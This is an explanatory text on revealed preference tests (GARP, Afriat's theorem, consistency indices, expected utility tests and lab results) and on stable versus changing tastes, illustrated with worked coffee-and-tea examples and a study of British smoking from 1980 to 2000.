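| March | £1 | £2 | 1 coffee, 2 teas | £5 | £4 |
| June | £2 | £1 | 2 coffees, 1 tea | £5 | £4 |

In March she reveals a strict preference for her March bundle over her June bundle, and in June she reveals the opposite. No utility function that increases with the quantity of each good can fit both purchases.

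With only two goods, WARP (in its lenient version) and GARP are equivalent, because every violation of GARP includes a reversal between two bundles. With three goods, choices can satisfy WARP but violate GARP. In the next record, a shopper buys one bag of fruit each week and always pays £2.

| | Apples | Bananas | Plums | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £2 | £1 | £3 | apples |
| Week 2 | £3 | £2 | £1 | bananas |
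| Week 3 | £1 | £3 | £2 | plums |

She reveals a preference for apples over bananas, bananas over plums, and plums over apples. She never reverses a preference between two fruits. In week 2, for example, apples cost more than she spent, so her purchase didn't reveal a preference for another fruit over apples. Her purchases therefore satisfy WARP but violate GARP. Someone with a fixed circular preference, like the stamp collector, could produce this record, but nobody with a fixed preference between the two bundles could produce the record of coffee and tea.

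### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises an increasing utility function satisfies GARP, because a violation would require a cycle of bundles in which each had at least as much utility as the next and one had strictly more. Some bundle would then have more utility than itself, which is impossible. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse: if a finite record of choices satisfies GARP, some increasing utility function fits it.

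The proof goes through a set of inequalities. Dziewulski and colleagues state the theorem as an equivalence between GARP, the existence of a suitable utility function, and the existence of a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each period such that, for every pair of periods s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(qₛ − qₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle she bought in period t, and λₜ is the value of money to her in that period, in units of utility per pound. The expression pₜ·(qₛ − qₜ) is the extra cost of bundle s over bundle t at period t's prices. The inequality limits how much better bundle s can be than bundle t. If bundle s would have cost £2 more in period t, its utility can exceed uₜ by at most 2λₜ, or else she should have found the extra money by buying less of other things. If it would have cost £2 less, its utility must be at least 2λₜ below uₜ.

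For the coffee and tea, each bundle would have cost £1 less than the one she bought. The inequalities are

u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂.

Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because both numbers are positive.

Now suppose she had bought 3 coffees and 1 tea in March, and 1 coffee and 3 teas in June. Each bundle cost £5 when she bought it and would have cost £7 in the other month. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 2λ₂. One solution is u₁ = u₂ = 5 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1.

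We can build a utility function from any solution. For each purchase, we take the formula uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(q − qₜ), which estimates the utility of any bundle q from its cost in period t. The utility of q is the lowest of these estimates. With x coffees and y teas, the March formula is 5 + (x + 2y − 5) = x + 2y, and the June formula is 2x + y, so

U(x, y) = the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y.

Everything she could afford in March satisfies x + 2y ≤ 5, so no affordable bundle had a utility above 5. Her March bundle has a utility of 5, the lower of its two estimates, 5 and 7. The same argument works for June. In general, the formula from period t gives every bundle she could afford in that period at most uₜ, and the inequalities ensure that every other formula gives the bundle she bought at least uₜ.

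This function makes her two bundles equally good. Another solution, with u₁ = 5 and u₂ = 6, makes her prefer the June bundle, and others make her prefer the March bundle. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem left only the zero and unit of the scale undetermined, whereas here even the ranking of the bundles she bought is undetermined.

We can still make some predictions from her record. Suppose coffee and tea now cost £1 each and she has £4 to spend, so she can afford either of her old bundles. If she bought more than 3 coffees, she would violate GARP, because her new bundle would have cost less than £5 in March, when she chose 3 coffees and 1 tea instead. If she bought fewer than 1 coffee, she would violate GARP in the same way, given her June purchase. We can therefore predict that she will buy between 1 and 3 coffees, if she spends all her money and her tastes have not changed.

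Afriat's utility function is always concave, which means that the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the average of their utilities. Any record that fits an increasing utility function therefore also fits a concave one, so Crawford and De Rock conclude that concavity has no testable implications here.

### The missing date

Afriat's theorem assumes stable tastes by using the same utility function U in every period, though its inequalities allow the value of money to change from one period to the next. If the shopper bought the same bundle in two periods, the inequalities would require the bundle's two utility numbers to be equal.

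If a record violates GARP, we can conclude only that at least one assumption is false. The shopper may not have maximised anything, or her tastes may have changed. The coffee drinker could have had a utility function of x·y⁴ in March and x⁴·y in June. With £5 to spend, she would maximise the first by spending £1 on coffee and £4 on tea, and the second by spending £4 on coffee and £1 on tea. Those are exactly her purchases, so she may have maximised her utility in both months.

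Conversely, people can pass the test even if their tastes have changed. Her purchases of 3 coffees and 1 tea in March and 1 coffee and 3 teas in June fit the single function U, but they also fit x³·y² in March and x²·y³ in June. The second description implies that she came to care less for coffee and more for tea. But coffee also became more expensive in June, so she would have bought less of it anyway, and we can't tell from the record whether a change in taste contributed.

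### How large a violation is

A record of purchases either passes or fails GARP, and a single careless purchase can make a long record fail. Afriat therefore proposed the *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI), which runs from 0 to 1. To calculate it, we compare each purchase only with bundles that would have cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which no violation of GARP remains.

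The coffee drinker spent £5 each time and rejected a bundle that cost £4. If we had cut both budgets to £4, she could only just have afforded the other bundle each time, so neither preference would be strict and the violation would disappear. Her index is therefore 4/5, or 0.8. If the other bundle had cost £4.75 in June and still £4 in March, the index would be 0.95, because breaking one link is enough to break a cycle.

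People who satisfy GARP have an index of 1, but some people who violate it do too, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out. If a link in a cycle depends on a bundle that cost exactly as much as the one chosen, the slightest cut in the budget removes that link, so the index is still 1.

On the usual interpretation, someone with an index of 0.8 may be wasting up to 20 per cent of her money. In Afriat's words, she "has a definite structure of wants" but pursues it inefficiently. But if the coffee drinker's wants changed between March and June, she wasted nothing. The index then reflects how much her wants changed and how much of that change the prices happened to reveal.

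Other indices have the same limitation. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the CCEI with three alternatives. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of a person's choices that satisfies GARP, which is one half for the coffee drinker. The money pump index measures how much a dealer could gain by trading on her reversals. He could buy each of her bundles for £4 in the month when she didn't want it and sell it to her for £5 in the month when she did, making a profit of £2 on her total spending of £10. The minimum cost index measures the lowest cost of removing enough revealed preferences to break every cycle.

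### How easily random choices pass

A test means little if almost any behaviour would pass it. *Power* is the test's ability to detect inconsistent behaviour, and economists often measure it with simulated shoppers who choose at random. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the idea to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers choosing randomly along their budget lines.

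Suppose a shopper has £5 to spend at the March prices and £5 at the June prices, and picks a point at random on each budget line. Her March bundle is cheaper in June only if it falls in the third of the March line with the fewest coffees. Her June bundle is cheaper in March only if it falls in the third of the June line with the fewest teas. She violates GARP if both happen, which has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. A random shopper therefore passes eight times out of nine, so passing is weak evidence that someone maximises utility.

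More purchases and more crossings between budgets make the test harder to pass, while growing incomes make it easier. Suppose the coffee drinker has £15 in June instead of £5, and her tastes change from x·y⁴ to x⁴·y as before. She buys 6 coffees and 3 teas, which would have cost £12 in March, when she had only £5. Her March purchase therefore does not reveal a preference for the March bundle over the June one, and no cycle can arise. In fact, every way of spending £15 in June gives a bundle that would have cost at least £7.50 in March, so she passes however her tastes change.

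This is a problem for records that cover many years. If people grow steadily richer, each budget may contain all the earlier ones. Their purchases can then reveal a preference for later bundles over earlier ones but never the reverse, so a household could lose its taste for meat entirely without violating GARP.

For people who satisfy GARP, the Afriat Power Index is the smallest change in their budgets that would produce a violation. If that change is large, as it would be for the shopper with £15, the test was weak.

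### Testing expected utility with a finite record

A bundle can also contain assets that pay money only if a particular event happens. Suppose that a "heads" asset pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads, and a "tails" asset pays £1 if it lands tails. Someone who buys 1 unit of heads and 2 of tails gets £1 if the coin lands heads and £2 if it lands tails. We can treat this portfolio like a bundle of coffee and tea, and apply GARP in the same way.

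Expected utility theory requires more. GARP lets a person rank whole portfolios in any way that favours more money over less. Under expected utility, the value of a portfolio must be

½ · u(money if heads) + ½ · u(money if tails),

and the same function u must apply to both sides of the coin. This is the state-independence assumption that Savage needed, now applied to a handful of actual choices instead of a complete ranking of acts.

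Under the extra requirements, even a single purchase can be inconsistent. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the same numbers as the coffee drinker's first purchase. Heads costs £1, tails costs £2, and a person buys 1 unit of heads and 2 of tails for £5. She could have bought 2 units of heads and 1 of tails for £4. With a fair coin, both portfolios give an even chance of £1 or £2, so she paid £1 more than she needed to for the same lottery. Her purchase satisfies GARP, as any single purchase does, but it violates *stochastic dominance*, the principle that a person should prefer one lottery to another if it gives her at least as high a chance of reaching every sum of money, and a higher chance of reaching some sum.

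Even when growing incomes ensure that a person's choices satisfy GARP, no fixed probabilities may explain them. Suppose nobody knows the chances of heads and tails. When tails costs more than heads, a man buys 1 unit of heads and 2 of tails for £5. Later the prices are reversed, and he spends £50 on 20 units of heads and 10 of tails. His second budget contains his first, so he satisfies GARP. But each time he bought more of the more expensive bet, which makes sense only if he thought it more likely to win. He must therefore have thought tails more likely the first time and heads more likely the second. No fixed probabilities can explain both purchases, although a change in his beliefs could.

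*Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2017) proved that a general test of expected utility needs to consider only a finite grid of portfolios, even though each purchase implies a preference for the chosen portfolio over infinitely many other affordable ones. The grid contains every portfolio in which each amount is either zero or an amount the person chose at some point. The following two purchases with a fair coin are an example.

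| | Price of heads | Price of tails | Heads bought | Tails bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | £1 | £2 | 4 | 1 | £6 |
| Second | £1 | £3 | 3 | 2 | £9 |

She satisfies GARP, since the second portfolio would have cost £7 at the first prices and she had only £6. The amounts on the grid are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. We look for utilities for these five amounts, increasing with the amount, that make each purchase at least as good as every affordable portfolio on the grid and strictly better than any that would have left money over. Most of the conditions are easy to meet. The two that matter are

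u(4) + u(1) ≥ u(2) + u(2) and u(3) + u(2) > u(4) + u(1).

The utilities 0, 1, 2, 3.5 and 4 satisfy all the conditions, so her purchases are consistent with expected utility. The purchases don't determine her utilities, even once we have set a zero and a unit. If we keep the other four numbers, u(3) could be anything between 3 and 4. The standard gamble would narrow this range, but we would have to ask her more questions.

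Economists usually also assume that people are risk-averse, so that each extra pound adds no more utility than the one before. These utilities break that rule, because the second pound adds 1 and the third adds 1.5. No other utilities would both fit her choices and obey the rule. In the first purchase, tails cost twice as much as heads, so for a risk-averse buyer a little extra money must have been worth twice as much at £1 as at £4. In the second, it must have been worth three times as much at £2 as at £3. But if the value of extra money never rises as she gets richer, the second purchase implies that it was worth at least three times as much at £1 as at £4, which contradicts the first. Concavity was untestable for bundles of groceries, but requiring it in a test of expected utility can cause choices to fail that would otherwise pass.

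The CCEI extends to expected utility if we again cut the budgets until some utility function of the required form fits. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, think this is the wrong correction, because risk-averse expected utility depends on how a person responds to relative prices rather than on how much she can spend. They instead measure how far relative prices would have to change. In the example above, the price of tails relative to heads was 2 in the first purchase and 3 in the second. If we multiply the first by about 1.22 and divide the second by the same factor, both become about 2.45 and the conflict disappears.

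Echenique and colleagues prove that we can interpret the 22 per cent equally well as an error in how she perceived prices, a fluctuation in her beliefs from one choice to the next, or a fluctuation in how much she values money after heads compared with tails. All three interpretations fit exactly the same records. So even when we know how far someone departs from expected utility, we can't tell from her purchases whether she made a mistake or her tastes shifted.

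### What the experiments found

In the standard experiment, a participant divides a budget between two or three assets, each of which pays out in one state. A computer then draws new prices, and she chooses again, up to 50 times. The prices vary widely and the budgets cross often, so the test has high power. According to Polisson and colleagues, almost no simulated participants who chose at random in a two-asset experiment with 50 rounds reached a CCEI of 0.9.

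The table gives the share of participants whose index reached a minimum score, first for utility maximisation in general and then for expected utility. The figures for the two-asset experiments come from Polisson and colleagues' analysis of data that other researchers collected.

| Participants | Number | Choices each | Minimum score | Utility maximisation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
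| Berkeley students, two assets | 93 | 50 | 0.90 | 81% | 52% |
| The same students | 93 | 50 | 0.95 | 66% | 32% |
| British Columbia students, two assets | 207 | 22 | 0.90 | over 80% | well over half of those |
| Dutch adults, two assets | 1,182 | 25 | 0.90 | almost 60% | about half of those |
| California students, three assets | 168 | 50 | 0.95 | 63% | 16% |
| Three assets, two chances unknown | 154 | 50 | 0.90 | at least 75% | 29% |

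Few people are perfectly consistent. Of the 93 Berkeley students, 16 satisfied GARP exactly and two fitted expected utility exactly. Most of the students came close to maximising some utility function, while the general public does somewhat worse. In a survey of 1,119 American adults who made 25 choices each, Echenique and colleagues report a median index of 0.889 for utility maximisation and 0.730 for expected utility.

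Dembo and colleagues report the experiment with 168 California students in *Ever Since Allais*. Each of the three states had a known probability of 1/3. The median index for utility maximisation was 0.968, and 27 students satisfied GARP exactly. No student satisfied stochastic dominance throughout, so none fitted expected utility exactly. The average index was 0.875 for dominance and 0.852 for expected utility.

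The small gap between these two averages matters for theories of risk. Since Allais, most rivals to expected utility have dropped the independence axiom but kept stochastic dominance. For 85 per cent of the students, the dominance score fell further below a perfect score than the expected utility score fell below the dominance score. A theory that keeps dominance can't account for the first shortfall, so it could describe most of these students only slightly better than expected utility does.

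The third asset makes the test of expected utility much stricter. Dembo and colleagues simulated people who chose at random but always respected dominance. More than 80 per cent of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility with two assets, but just over 20 per cent did with three. The two-asset results in the table may therefore overstate how well the theory fits, though how much depends on the simulation. Polisson and colleagues ran a simulation with two equally likely states that required dominance only up to a score of 0.9, and just 13 per cent of their simulated participants reached 0.9 for expected utility.

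The third asset also makes it possible to violate GARP without violating WARP. But every student who violated GARP also violated WARP, so each reversed at least one preference between two portfolios. Stable but intransitive preferences could explain someone who bought apples, bananas and plums in turn, but they can't explain these reversals. The remaining explanations are that the students made mistakes, had no settled preference between some portfolios, or changed what they wanted during the experiment.

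The last row of the table comes from *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed an experiment from 2014. Participants knew that state 2 had a chance of 1/3 but not how the other 2/3 was divided between states 1 and 3. The scores for utility maximisation and for expected utility were statistically indistinguishable from those in the experiment with known chances, although the economist Daniel Ellsberg had argued in 1961 that people avoid unknown chances in ways that Savage's theory can't explain. The median index for utility maximisation was 0.964, and 20 of the 154 participants satisfied GARP exactly.

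When the researchers allowed for more flexible theories, in which the weights on states 1 and 3 vary from one choice to the next, 68 per cent of participants scored above 0.9, compared with 29 per cent for expected utility. These theories can explain some choices that fixed probabilities can't. Suppose that state 1's asset is cheaper than state 2's, but a participant buys more of state 2's. If she has fixed probabilities, she must think that state 1 has a chance below 1/3. The prices of assets 1 and 3 are then swapped, and she again buys more of state 2's asset than of state 3's, which is now cheaper, so she must think that state 3's chance is below 1/3 too. But the two chances must add up to 2/3, so they can't both be below 1/3. Someone who dislikes unknown chances could easily choose this way, and her choices needn't violate GARP.

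### Why one session strains the assumption least

A participant whose beliefs about states 1 and 3 changed between two rounds could make the same purchases as one who dislikes unknown chances. Such a change is unlikely in these experiments, because nothing happens between rounds to cause it. She doesn't learn which state occurred until the end. The computer then picks one round at random and pays her for that round alone, so she doesn't grow richer between rounds or have a chance to tire of what she has bought. She makes all her choices in a single session, and the prizes are always money.

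Between March and June, the weather changed, the coffee drinker drank what she had bought, and she may have read something about caffeine or moved in with a tea drinker. If her record contains a violation, a change of taste is at least as good an explanation as a mistake, whereas in a laboratory record a mistake is usually the better explanation.

Even a short session doesn't guarantee stable tastes. People get tired, and Chen and colleagues found that learning over successive rounds affected how consistently participants chose. An experimenter can look for drift by testing each half of a session separately, then both together. If someone passes in each half but fails on the whole, her tastes or her way of choosing may have changed in between. The comparison needs some care, since a test on fewer choices is easier to pass.

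Chen and colleagues also compared choices in a session with choices over a longer period. They invited 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain to make 22 choices between two assets, and scored the same people's purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months. The two sets of scores were uncorrelated on any of the four indices. In a second experiment, 302 other customers made choices about risk, about sharing money and about food, and their scores on the three tasks were moderately correlated.

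Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be made up of several skills, so that someone can be good at dividing a budget between assets but bad at shopping. They also found that supermarket purchases were more random than choices in the experiment, and that the consistency of the purchases varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. The effect of the season suggests that the supermarket and experimental scores may not measure the same thing. A customer who wants stews in January and salads in July can get a low score over 24 months of shopping without making a mistake, whereas she made all 22 choices in the experiment in the same season.

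## Separating a change of taste from a change of price

A woman may listen to more opera at forty than she did at twenty because her tastes have changed, because tickets have become cheaper, because she earns more, or because she has learned to follow the plots. If one of the last three reasons explains the change, a single utility function can still describe her at both ages.

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that economists always look for an explanation of this kind. The title, Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", is usually taken to mean that argument must stop once it reaches a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker suggest instead that we don't argue about tastes for the same reason that we don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They therefore treat tastes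 as stable over time and similar among people, and use prices and incomes to explain differences in behaviour. They think this assumption, applied consistently, even rules out impatience, since someone who cares less about a pleasure because it is a year away will care more about it as the year passes.

### Producing what we want

On the usual account, a household gets utility directly from the goods it buys, such as concert tickets. In Stigler and Becker's model, it gets utility from "commodities" that it produces for itself. One of these is music appreciation, which nobody sells. A listener can produce it from her time, her knowledge of music and perhaps a concert ticket.

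The household maximises U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Z is the amount of one commodity. The function U never changes, but the cost of producing each commodity does. This cost, called the commodity's *shadow price*, depends on the market prices of the goods used, the value of the household members' time, and their skill.

The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain this pattern by assuming that tastes stay fixed and that listening builds skill. For example, if an hour of a listener's time is worth £10 and yields one unit of appreciation when she is a beginner, each unit costs her £10. If an hour yields two units after a year of listening, each unit costs £5, and she consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper.

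This calculation leaves out one benefit. Each hour of listening also adds to her skill and so saves her time later. Stigler and Becker subtract the value of that saving, which they call A, so the shadow price of a unit of appreciation is

(value of an hour) / (units that an extra hour produces) − A.

A shrinks towards zero as she nears the end of her life and has fewer years left to use the skill. The model therefore implies that young people listen partly as an investment, and that the habit may be stronger among the young than the old.

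Appreciating music more does not always take more hours of listening. If experience halves the price of appreciation and a listener then wants four times as much, she will listen for twice as long. If she wants only one and a half times as much, she will listen for three quarters as long. So her hours grow with experience only if her demand responds strongly to the price.

For heroin, Stigler and Becker reverse the effect of experience. The commodity is euphoria, and each dose reduces the user's capacity to produce it in future. Suppose that after some months he needs twice as much heroin for the same euphoria. If the higher cost makes him cut his euphoria by a fifth, his heroin use rises to 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 times its earlier level. He uses more and enjoys it less, though his desire for euphoria hasn't changed. In this model, use grows because the user is insensitive to price, whereas people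 commonly think that addiction causes the insensitivity. The model also implies, uncomfortably, that a user who foresaw all the consequences would be worse off if someone stopped him.

Stigler and Becker use stable tastes to explain fashion, apparently the clearest case of changing taste, in which people pay a good deal for a coat and will not wear it three years later. They suppose that the buyer wants social distinction, which is the sum of what his surroundings give him and what he adds by his own efforts. Distinction is scarce, so when his neighbours adopt a new style he loses some of his, and he buys the new style to make up the loss, though his desire for distinction has not changed. On this account, fashion should matter most for things that other people can see and that soon wear out, so there are fashions in clothes but not in car pistons. It should also matter more in rich countries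 than in poor ones, even if people everywhere have the same tastes.

### Does a good explanation have to be true?

A stable-taste model can fit someone's behaviour without being true. We saw earlier that the axioms rule out no choices if we may redescribe the options however we like after seeing what someone chose. A stable-taste model would likewise rule out nothing if it could attribute every rise in consumption to a rise in some hidden skill.

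Stigler and Becker accept that they cannot prove their thesis directly, because it is a claim about the world and not a proposition of logic. They would judge it by how much it explains compared with the alternative. They complain that economists who appeal to a change of taste have usually stopped looking for an explanation, and they say they know of no significant behaviour that assuming different tastes has helped to explain.

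This is a reasonable reply where their model makes predictions that could turn out to be false. It implies, for instance, that a tax will do little to reduce addicts' use of a harmful addictive good but will considerably reduce the use of a beneficial one. Economists can check this prediction by measuring how demand responds when prices change. The reply is less convincing as a reason to believe that nobody's tastes ever change, because a model may predict purchases well and still be wrong about why people make them.

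The coffee drinker from the previous section shows how similar the two explanations can be. In March, when coffee cost £1 and tea £2, she bought 1 coffee and 2 teas. In June the prices were reversed and she bought 2 coffees and 1 tea, which violated GARP. Suppose she wants enjoyment, and a cup of tea always yields one unit of it. A cup of coffee yields half a unit in March but two units in June, because she has learned to appreciate it. A unit of enjoyment then costs £2 from either drink in March and £1 from either drink in June. She has no reason to prefer one way of spending her £5 to another, so both purchases are consistent with a constant desire for enjoyment.

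If we write her utility in terms of x cups of coffee and y cups of tea, it changes from ½x + y to 2x + y. The same two functions would describe her if she had come to like coffee more. The explanations differ only if we add a claim about where skill comes from. Stigler and Becker do this by making skill depend on past consumption and education. A single coffee in March seems too little practice to make her four times as good at enjoying it.

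### A taste term for one good

Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, take the opposite approach. They allow tastes to change and calculate how large the change must have been to account for a person's purchases. In their model, the utility of a bundle q in period t is

v(q) + αₜ q¹.

The function v is the person's base utility, which stays the same in every period. The quantity of good 1 in the bundle is q¹, and the taste term αₜ is the extra utility that each unit of good 1 gives her in period t. If αₜ rises, she is willing to give up more of other goods for another unit of good 1, whatever bundle she has. Her willingness to trade any two other goods for each other, starting from a given bundle, stays the same.

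Adams and colleagues then add the taste term to Afriat's inequalities. For every pair of periods s and t, there must be numbers such that

vₛ ≤ vₜ + λₜ pₜ·(qₛ − qₜ) − αₜ(q¹ₛ − q¹ₜ).

As before, λₜ is the value of a pound in units of utility, and it must be positive. The inequality compares base utilities. If bundle s contains more of good 1 than bundle t, some of its appeal in period t came from the taste term, and the new final term subtracts that part. A further condition, αₜ ≤ λₜp¹ₜ, where p¹ₜ is the price of good 1, ensures that base utility does not fall as she gets more of the good. If every taste term is zero, the inequalities reduce to Afriat's.

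Let good 1 be coffee, March period 1 and June period 2. For the coffee drinker the inequalities are

v₂ ≤ v₁ − λ₁ − α₁ and v₁ ≤ v₂ − λ₂ + α₂.

The two inequalities have no solution without the taste terms. Adding those terms allows solutions such as v₁ = 1, v₂ = 0, λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 2, α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 3. The first inequality then becomes 0 ≤ 1 − 1 and the second becomes 1 ≤ 0 − 2 + 3, so both hold.

We can express the taste term as a change in price. In June it adds 3 units of utility to each coffee, and a pound is worth 2 units, so the change in taste is worth £1.50 a cup. Subtracting this from the actual price gives the *virtual price*,

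2 − 3/2 = £0.50.

A person with her March tastes would have bought her June bundle if coffee had cost 50p. At that price the June bundle costs £2 and the March bundle £2.50. Her June purchase therefore no longer reveals a preference for the June bundle over the March one, and the contradiction disappears.

The method we used to build a utility function from Afriat's inequalities gives a base utility of x + 2y − 4. In June we add the taste term, 3x, to get 4x + 2y − 4. These functions rank bundles the same way as ½x + y and 2x + y, respectively. So the taste term of 3x and a fourfold increase in skill describe the same change in her choices.

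Her purchases also fit many other taste changes. Any June virtual price for coffee that is at least zero but below £1 removes the contradiction. We could also remove it by keeping her taste for coffee fixed and assuming that she came to like tea less. For example, a taste term of −3 for tea in June is enough, since it raises tea's virtual price from £1 to £2.50.

To choose among the solutions, Adams and colleagues set the first period's taste term to zero, fix the scale of utility, and minimise the sum of squares of the other taste terms. In the example, with λ₁ = 1, the smallest possible α₂ is 2, which requires λ₂ = 1 and gives a virtual price of zero. This taste term is smaller than 3, but it is worth £2 a cup instead of £1.50, because a pound buys less utility in this solution. Which change is smallest therefore depends on whether we measure it in utility or money.

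### Why a change in one taste fits almost any record

Adams and colleagues prove that letting a person's taste for just one good change over time is enough to rationalise any record of purchases, provided the quantity of that good differs in every period. In that case, the model rules out nothing, even though it seems much stricter than one in which the person's taste for every good can change in every period.

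The theorem builds on a 1988 result by the economist Hal Varian. Varian considered a record from which the price of one good is missing. If the person bought a different quantity of that good in every period, we can always fill in prices that make the record satisfy GARP. We make the missing prices so high that a bundle with more of the good always costs more than a bundle with less. A purchase can then reveal a preference only for a bundle with more of the good over a bundle with less, so no chain of such preferences can return to its starting point.

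When tastes can change, virtual prices replace actual ones, and nobody observes virtual prices. The good whose taste term varies in effect has a missing price, even though its shop price is recorded.

The following example shows how permissive this is.

| | Cigarettes | Coffee | Tea | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | £1 | £1 | £2 | 10 cigarettes, 1 coffee, 2 teas |
| June | £1 | £2 | £1 | 11 cigarettes, 2 coffees, 1 tea |

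In March both bundles cost £15, and in June she spent £16 when the March bundle would have cost £14. These choices violate GARP, apparently because of the coffee and tea. Suppose we take her June tastes as the base and say that she cared less for cigarettes in March, so their virtual price that month was £2. The March bundle then costs £25 and the June bundle £26. She could not have afforded the June bundle in March, so her purchase that month reveals no preference between the two, and GARP is no longer violated. Because the June bundle contains one more cigarette, a change in her taste for tobacco can explain a reversal between coffee and tea. The model permits this because her base ranking of coffee and tea may depend on how much she smokes.

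If she had smoked ten cigarettes in both months, the taste term would have dropped out of the inequalities, and no change in her taste for tobacco could have explained the other purchases. Outside such cases, the hypothesis that only one taste changed cannot be tested. We can still calculate the smallest change in taste that would fit her purchases, which can be informative when we have independent reasons to think that a particular taste has changed.

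### Smoking in Britain from 1980 to 2000

Adams and colleagues chose tobacco because people had learned more about its effects on health. The price of tobacco also rose considerably relative to other goods between 1980 and 2000, so a fall in smoking might have been due to prices, tastes or both.

Their data come from the UK Family Expenditure Survey, which recorded the spending of about 7,000 randomly selected households a year. They used every second year of the survey and studied people who were between 25 and 35 in 1980, because few smokers start after 25. They split the sample into people who had left school at the minimum age, then 15, and people who had stayed longer. Within each group, they defined light, moderate and heavy smokers as those at the 55th, 65th and 75th percentiles of the share of spending that went on tobacco.

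The survey interviewed different households each time, so these six "smokers" are positions in a distribution, not individuals followed for twenty years. Treating each position as one consumer requires assuming that changes in taste never alter the order of smokers within an education group. Adams and colleagues call this assumption "strong but not incredible".

Rising incomes were also a problem, because a growing budget can hide any change in taste. The researchers therefore estimated what each group would have bought at the new prices if it had just enough money to afford its previous bundle. They then calculated the smallest taste terms that would make all six sequences of purchases fit a common base utility function, and repeated the estimates on 1,000 random resamples of the data to measure their precision.

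Price alone could not account for the decline in any of the six groups. Every group's virtual price differed significantly from the actual price over the period, although the taste terms for low-education heavy smokers were indistinguishable from zero in several years. Among light and moderate smokers, the tastes of the more educated moved further away from tobacco than those of the less educated, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two education groups did not overlap.

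Among heavy smokers, the estimated share of spending on tobacco fell from about 7 to 2.5 per cent in the more educated group, and only from 10.7 to 9.4 per cent in the less educated one. But the estimates of taste for the two groups overlapped and were too imprecise to establish a difference. Adams and colleagues suggest that heavy smokers' tastes may be more durable because nicotine addiction is partly genetic.

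They also repeated the analysis for moderate and heavy smokers, accounting for how much people drank. Education made a significant difference among moderate smokers who drank little, but not among heavy smokers who also drank heavily, whose willingness to pay for tobacco hardly changed. For the combinations in between, the paper's results and its conclusion are inconsistent.

A campaign that makes people want cigarettes less raises the virtual price of tobacco, so it affects purchases much as a tax would. A government can then use virtual prices to compare the two policies in the same units. The comparison assumes that people's tastes for other goods did not change and that what they smoked in one period did not affect their tastes in the next. Adams and colleagues took observations two years apart partly to weaken the effect of habit.

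Their use of "taste" also covers more than fundamental preferences. A smoker who cuts down after learning that smoking causes disease may have the same fundamental preferences as before, and prefer to smoke less only because her beliefs have changed. Stigler and Becker would not call this a change of taste. They treat knowledge as an input to the commodities a household produces, and remark that berries are not food to someone who doesn't know whether they are poisonous. They could say that the better-informed smoker faces a higher shadow price for whatever she gets from smoking. Her purchases don't show whether her taste or that shadow price has changed.

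### Limiting how tastes may change

A model of changing tastes becomes testable again if it restricts how tastes can change. Habit models do this by making a person's present choices depend on her past consumption according to a fixed rule. In Stigler and Becker's account of music, two people with the same education and history of listening must have the same skill, so we cannot use skill to explain differences in their behavior.

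Ferreira and Gravel (2017), in *Choice with Time*, describe a simpler kind of habit. In each period, a person chooses either what she likes best on the menu or whatever she chose last time. Suppose a diner picks beef over dahl on Monday. Offered beef or fish on the next two days, she picks beef on Tuesday and fish on Wednesday. No single strict ranking fits the last two choices, but the habit model does, because she may like fish best and have chosen beef on Tuesday out of habit. The model then predicts that if she is offered beef or fish again on Thursday, she will choose fish, since it is both her favourite and her last choice.

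Another restriction limits how often tastes may change. Suppose a diner can have beef or dahl on each of three days. If she chooses beef, beef and dahl, she may have become a vegetarian after the second day. If she chooses beef, dahl and beef, her tastes must have changed twice. The two records contain the same choices in a different order, so a test that ignores dates cannot distinguish them.

Ferreira and Gravel prove that a dated record of choices fits at most one change of preference if, from the first choice that contradicts earlier ones onwards, the choices don't contradict one another. The method extends to two or more changes, but if we allow a change in every period, any behaviour will fit. The coffee drinker's record is too short to fail even the strictest version of this test, because one change between two purchases can always explain them.

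Ferreira and Gravel also consider people who learn what they like by trying things. Such a person must be consistent only when choosing among options she has already tried. She might pick chicken on the first day and then beef over chicken on the second, when she has never had beef. If she picks chicken over beef on the third day, she has tried both, so the choice reveals a settled preference. Choosing beef over chicken on the fourth day would then contradict the model. We therefore need the date of a choice to know what she had tried by then.

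### Comparing many people

We can also let individual tastes change in any way and look at a whole population. Suppose we randomly assign shoppers to two groups and give each shopper £5 to spend on coffee and tea. One group faces March prices and the other faces June prices. Some bundles that cost exactly £5 in March would cost less in June, and some that cost exactly £5 in June would have cost less in March. A shopper who would choose the first kind at March prices and the second kind at June prices would violate GARP.

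If 60 per cent of the first group choose bundles of the first kind, and 60 per cent of the second group choose bundles of the second kind, the two groups can't have the same distribution of tastes. If they did, at least 20 per cent of people would have tastes that lead to both choices, which is impossible. This *random utility* test requires only one choice from each person, so it doesn't matter whether anyone's tastes change later.

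Kashaev and Aguiar (2022), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Dynamic Random Utility Models*, extend this approach to people who make choices in several periods. Each person has a utility function for each period and maximises the current one. The functions may be identical, unrelated, or connected in any other way. The taste terms of Adams and colleagues are a special case.

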